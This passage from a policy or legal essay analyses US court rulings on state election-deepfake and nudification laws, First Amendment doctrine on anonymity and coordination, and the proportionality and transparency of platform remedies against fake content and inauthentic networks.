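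This finding is awkward for supporters of content rules, who want each rule to target a defined harm. A law that targets damage to a candidate will punish criticism and permit praise. California could have covered flattering fakes too, but that would have restricted more speech without making the law less content-based.

California argued that its law, AB 2839, resembled laws against fraud and defamation. The court replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie or suffered actual injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. Defamation law also allows only the people harmed to sue. Under AB 2839, almost anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost, and the judge feared that people would sue to harass speakers they disliked.

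The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But the state had not shown that milder measures would fail. It could pay for public education, rely on fact-checking, or limit the law to lies that interfere with voting or misstate the time and place of a vote. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes as a solution already working at scale. Indicator's findings suggest that crowdsourced fact-checking on Instagram misses most false posts, but the burden of proof lay with the state.

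California's law allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, but the judge still ruled against it. The disclaimer had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and the judge wrote that such a requirement "would kill the joke".

Hawaii's law required deceptive election-related deepfake videos to carry a disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, with a citation to the original footage. The law applied from February of each election year until the general election. The satirical website the Babylon Bee sued, and a judge struck down the requirement in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes at length. Experts for both sides agreed that teaching people about digital media and politics would help them recognise fakes. The state's expert objected that this would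 take more resources than a ban, but the judge answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

She also found the law too vague. Speakers had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of changing votes, and officials would have to make the same guess when deciding whom to prosecute, which would let them favour their own side. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire.

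The Montana case involved something closer to ordinary campaigning. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates for its flyers, and three candidates complained. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that the judge considered the law content-based, viewpoint-based and too broad. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the law required disclaimers only on negative advertisements. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026) notes that the order let the committee run the advertisements it had planned for the general election. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

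AB 2655 put the duty on platforms, so the challenge to it also involved Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that a judge struck down the law. On appeal, the plaintiffs defend the judge's conclusion that the law conflicts with Section 230, and they also argue that it violates the First Amendment.

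X Corp. used both arguments against Minnesota's law, with less success. In July 2025 a judge paused its constitutional claims until an appeals court decided a related case, but let the Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). She then ruled against X because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). FindLaw explains that users might face charges for sharing fakes, but that she thought X itself was unlikely to act with the reckless disregard the law requires. X amended its complaint, and Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

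Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, also sued over the Minnesota law. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it for Franson because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The law has survived on grounds of timing and standing, and its ban could still fail for the same reasons as California's.

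### Acting together and speaking anonymously

The First Amendment also protects people who organise, so the rulings on deepfakes do not show that a coordination law would be constitutional. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama have the civil rights organisation's membership list, because members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it held that white merchants could not make Black residents of a Mississippi county pay for business lost in a peaceful boycott. Some participants had used or threatened violence, but the Court held that others were not liable merely for belonging to the same group.

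The boycott depended on coordination. Organisers agreed on demands, held meetings and posted people outside shops to record who broke the boycott. A law that applied whenever people acted together to put pressure on others would have covered the organisers. It would also cover the 3,000 volunteers in case D, who have only agreed on a time.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is even closer to the dispute over false personas. Margaret McIntyre wrote and handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, and signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which made one author sound like a group. Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. The Supreme Court struck down the law and called anonymous political writing an honourable tradition.

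The operator in case B misleads readers in a way that McIntyre did not, though a defender could say he is only doing what she did with better tools. Readers of McIntyre's leaflet knew that its author was withholding her name, and could discount the claim to speak for other parents. Readers of 40 comments with 40 names and faces have no reason to suspect that one person wrote them. A law could leave anonymity alone and forbid only false multiplicity, meaning one speaker posing as many. The Court has not ruled on that distinction.

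Enforcing the distinction could still threaten anonymity. A platform that wants proof that 40 accounts belong to 40 people may ask for telephone numbers or identity documents, and a dissident may stop posting rather than provide them. Software that looks for coordination also maps who acts with whom. For a protest movement, this map is close to the list that Alabama wanted, and a government could demand it from the platform. Enforcing a content rule doesn't require such a map. Fisher and colleagues, however, consider readers' interest in knowing who is behind what they read a powerful reason against anonymity on social media, though one that other reasons can outweigh.

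Groups with little money are also more likely to look like manipulators. A rich donor can buy advertisements or a television station and reach millions openly through one account. People without that money have to rely on many people posting, so they share templates, post at an agreed hour and ask everyone to use the same hashtag, and detectors look for these patterns. In Nizzoli and colleagues' data, for example, the British pension campaigners looked more coordinated than supporters of the large parties.

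### Neutral wording and uneven effects

American courts do not treat a neutrally worded law as content-based just because it mainly affects one side of a debate. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law mostly affected opponents of abortion, but the Court treated it as neutral because anyone who stood there broke it, whatever they said. The Court still struck the law down because it restricted far more speech than necessary. A neutrally worded law does count as content-based if legislators adopted it because they disagreed with a message.

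The number of removals on each side cannot show whether a platform is fair. Suppose two rival movements have 10,000 accounts each. On one platform, the first has 300 fake accounts and the second has 100, and the platform removes exactly those. On another platform, each movement has 100 fakes, but the detector also removes 200 genuine members of the first movement. Both platforms report 300 removals against 100, though only the second platform has treated anyone unfairly. An auditor would have to compare false positive rates for each group to tell the two platforms apart.

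Those rates can differ widely between political groups, as they did in the TeleTwin experiment. Content rules can also be uneven. A moderator may find a joke funnier when it is about a politician he dislikes, and the judge in the Hawaii case feared that officials would let such preferences decide whom they targeted.

### What each remedy costs

Coordination rules have an initial advantage over content rules in United States law, but not in international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict expression only by law, only as far as necessary, and only for an aim on a fixed list that includes other people's rights and public order. The restriction must also be proportionate, so the state should choose the least restrictive measure that works. A narrow ban on intimate fakes can meet these conditions more easily than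 a broad ban on organised posting, even though the ban on fakes depends on content.

A law restricting expression must be clear enough for people to tell what it forbids, and a state that copied Meta's phrase "particularly sophisticated" would struggle to meet that requirement. A legitimate aim is easier to show. Intimate fakes violate privacy, and the UN Human Rights Committee has said that voters should be able to form opinions free of manipulative interference, which could justify action against false crowds. Necessity is harder to show for false crowds, because researchers have found little evidence that they change people's minds.

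Proportionality depends on the remedy as well as the rule:

| Remedy | What the speaker loses | What happens if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Some credibility | Viewers may doubt genuine footage |
| Reduced reach | Many potential viewers | The speaker may never find out |
| Removal of a post | That post | Readers lose something lawful |
| Account ban | Past and future posts on every subject | Lawful speech disappears with the rest |

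A label seems to be the mildest remedy, and Fisher and colleagues describe it as answering speech with "more speech". In the United States, a platform that adds its own notice is speaking for itself, but a state that orders a satirist to add one is forcing him to speak, which is why the California judge applied strict scrutiny to the disclaimer requirement. In case A, a label would not help the victim, so removal is the mildest measure that works.

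Reducing the reach of the war clips in case C is better than removing them, because little depends on any single clip, but users can appeal only if they are notified. Stopping payments burdens speech even less.

Account bans burden free expression the most. Suppose that in one year a content detector wrongly removes 1,000 posts, and a coordination detector wrongly closes 50 accounts whose owners would each have posted five times a week. The coordination detector makes far fewer mistakes, but they prevent 13,000 posts over the following year. American courts are especially wary of bans ordered by a government. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media.

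In case B, a ban can be proportionate if the platform closes the 40 personas and lets the operator keep one account under his own name or an honest pseudonym. He can still express all his opinions, but can no longer make them appear to come from many people. Facebook's 2019 rules went much further, because they also removed authentic accounts. In case D, the mildest measure that would inform readers is a notice that the posts belong to a campaign, and the platform may need no measure if the volunteers already say so.

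### Why some content is easier to regulate

Fraud laws depend on content, yet they rarely raise the objections that political deepfake laws do. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice takes money from a particular person, who believed the lie and can prove the loss. No court has to decide whether the lie was good for public debate. The same reasoning applies to a fake that gives voters the wrong election date, since an official can check the date and a voter who believes it loses a vote. The California judge suggested a law of this kind as a narrower alternative.

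Impersonation is similar when someone pretends to be an official or uses another person's face to gain something. The question is harder when the target is a politician and the purpose is mockery, because parody works by imitation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the Kohls case, compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials but conceded that it was broader.

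Intimate images involve an identifiable victim, and whether that person consented settles most of the question. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. A fake does not reveal a private fact, so a state has to justify banning it by other harms, such as humiliation and the loss of control over one's own likeness. But intimate fakes contain little political speech to weigh against those harms. A legal commentator told MPR News (2026) that Minnesota would probably have an easier time defending a law on intimate AI images than California had defending its election law.

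That prediction concerned a ban on "nudification" technology, which Minnesota's legislature passed in May 2026 with one vote against. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the ban applies to tools that add realistic intimate parts to a picture of a person and carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before the ban took effect, arguing that it was overbroad and content-based, and the US Justice Department supported the company. The judge refused to suspend the law. In *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, Klasfeld (2026) quotes the judge as writing that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

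The decision is weaker evidence about free speech than it seems, because the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that a company with a genuine fear of irreparable harm would have acted sooner. xAI has appealed. A ban on tools could prevent people from making lawful images, such as a consenting adult's picture of herself, which a law against sharing would not affect.

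### People whom fakes silence

A weak rule can also discourage speech. Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, wrote in 2018 that she had begun to censor herself online after strangers spread a fake pornographic video of her. The women in the Oversight Board's September 2026 rulings were a councillor and a health campaigner, and both became targets while taking part in public life. If such people stop standing for office or giving interviews, the public won't hear what they would have said.

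American constitutional law gives this loss limited weight. The First Amendment stops a government from silencing the councillor but doesn't require it to protect her from a stranger with an AI tool. A state can cite her participation as an interest that justifies a law, but the law must then pass strict scrutiny. Human rights law gives her interests and the stranger's more equal weight, because it protects privacy and reputation as well as expression and can require states to protect people from one another.

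We can weigh the two people's interests by asking what each can still say after the decision. If a platform removes the fake nude in case A, the man can still write whatever he likes about his colleague, short of threats or libel, so he loses almost nothing that he could not express in another way. If the picture stays, she may stop posting under her own name. Removing a parody of a candidate is different, because the imitation may be the whole point, and a politician usually has many ways to answer.

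Powerful people can make the same argument by saying that ridicule is driving them from public life, and a rule based on that claim would shield them from the critics who most need protection. A safer rule would cover fabricated sexual images and private conduct but allow invented speeches that viewers can recognise as mockery. That rule would have protected the campaigner. The councillor's case is harder to classify, because the fake attributed a hateful opinion to her and Meta thought it was a joke. It is also hard to know how many people fakes silence, because people who decide not to speak leave no posts to count.

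Coordination rules protect speakers too. Forty personas that insult a campaigner every morning may drive her away even if no single message is bad enough to remove. Under a coordination rule, the platform can stop them once it shows that one person runs them all.

### Publishing the evidence

People outside a platform can often judge whether it was right to remove a post, because somebody has a copy. If the platform removes 40 accounts because one person ran them, its evidence may be log-in records that only its staff have seen, so users have to rely on a decision that outsiders cannot check.

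François and douek therefore value the disclosures that platforms began to make after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Companies published regular reports of takedowns and gave the underlying data to outside researchers and sometimes to the public. François and douek see these disclosures as a way to hold companies to account for decisions that shape public debate. The disclosures also allow researchers to study errors, since detectors can be tested only on operations that platforms have disclosed or researchers have invented.

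François and douek found that by 2021 platforms were applying behaviour and actor rules to more subjects, including conspiracy movements and domestic networks, without publishing comparable information about them. TikTok had adopted Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" but did not publish regular disclosures as Facebook did. The expansion made mistakes more serious, because a platform that wrongly removes a domestic movement silences citizens in their own political debate.

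They also warn that unclear rules can distort incentives and mislead the public about how common influence operations are. A company that earns praise for exposing a foreign network has a reason to announce that case and say little about a fan club it closed by mistake. Counts of removed networks can rise because a company looked harder or changed its definition. Reports would also have to include reversed decisions and the kind of evidence behind each takedown to reveal errors.

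Full publication could show operators which mistakes gave them away. Reddit said it was initially silent about Russian accounts because it did not want to reveal what it knew during an investigation. If the platform was wrong, an archive would also expose innocent people as supposed foreign agents. Giving access to vetted researchers instead, with ordinary users' names removed, would reduce both risks and still allow an independent check.

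Platforms have also tried notifying the audience. Twitter notified about 1.4 million people who might have interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and Facebook and Tumblr sent similar notices. The companies soon dropped the practice, and François and douek could find no published explanation. Such notices remove no speech, and they address the false impression directly because readers learn that the people who seemed to agree with them did not exist.

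Requiring such disclosures in the United States also raises a First Amendment problem, because a duty to publish compels a company to speak. The California judge cited an appeals court ruling that even a pure transparency law must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues for a more relaxed standard for laws that require companies to give accurate information about their products. It was defending a California law on generative AI that xAI is challenging, and the appeal is pending. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether a duty to explain individual removals would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. Under that test, a duty to describe each takedown in a short report would be easier to defend than a duty to send every user a detailed account of the evidence.
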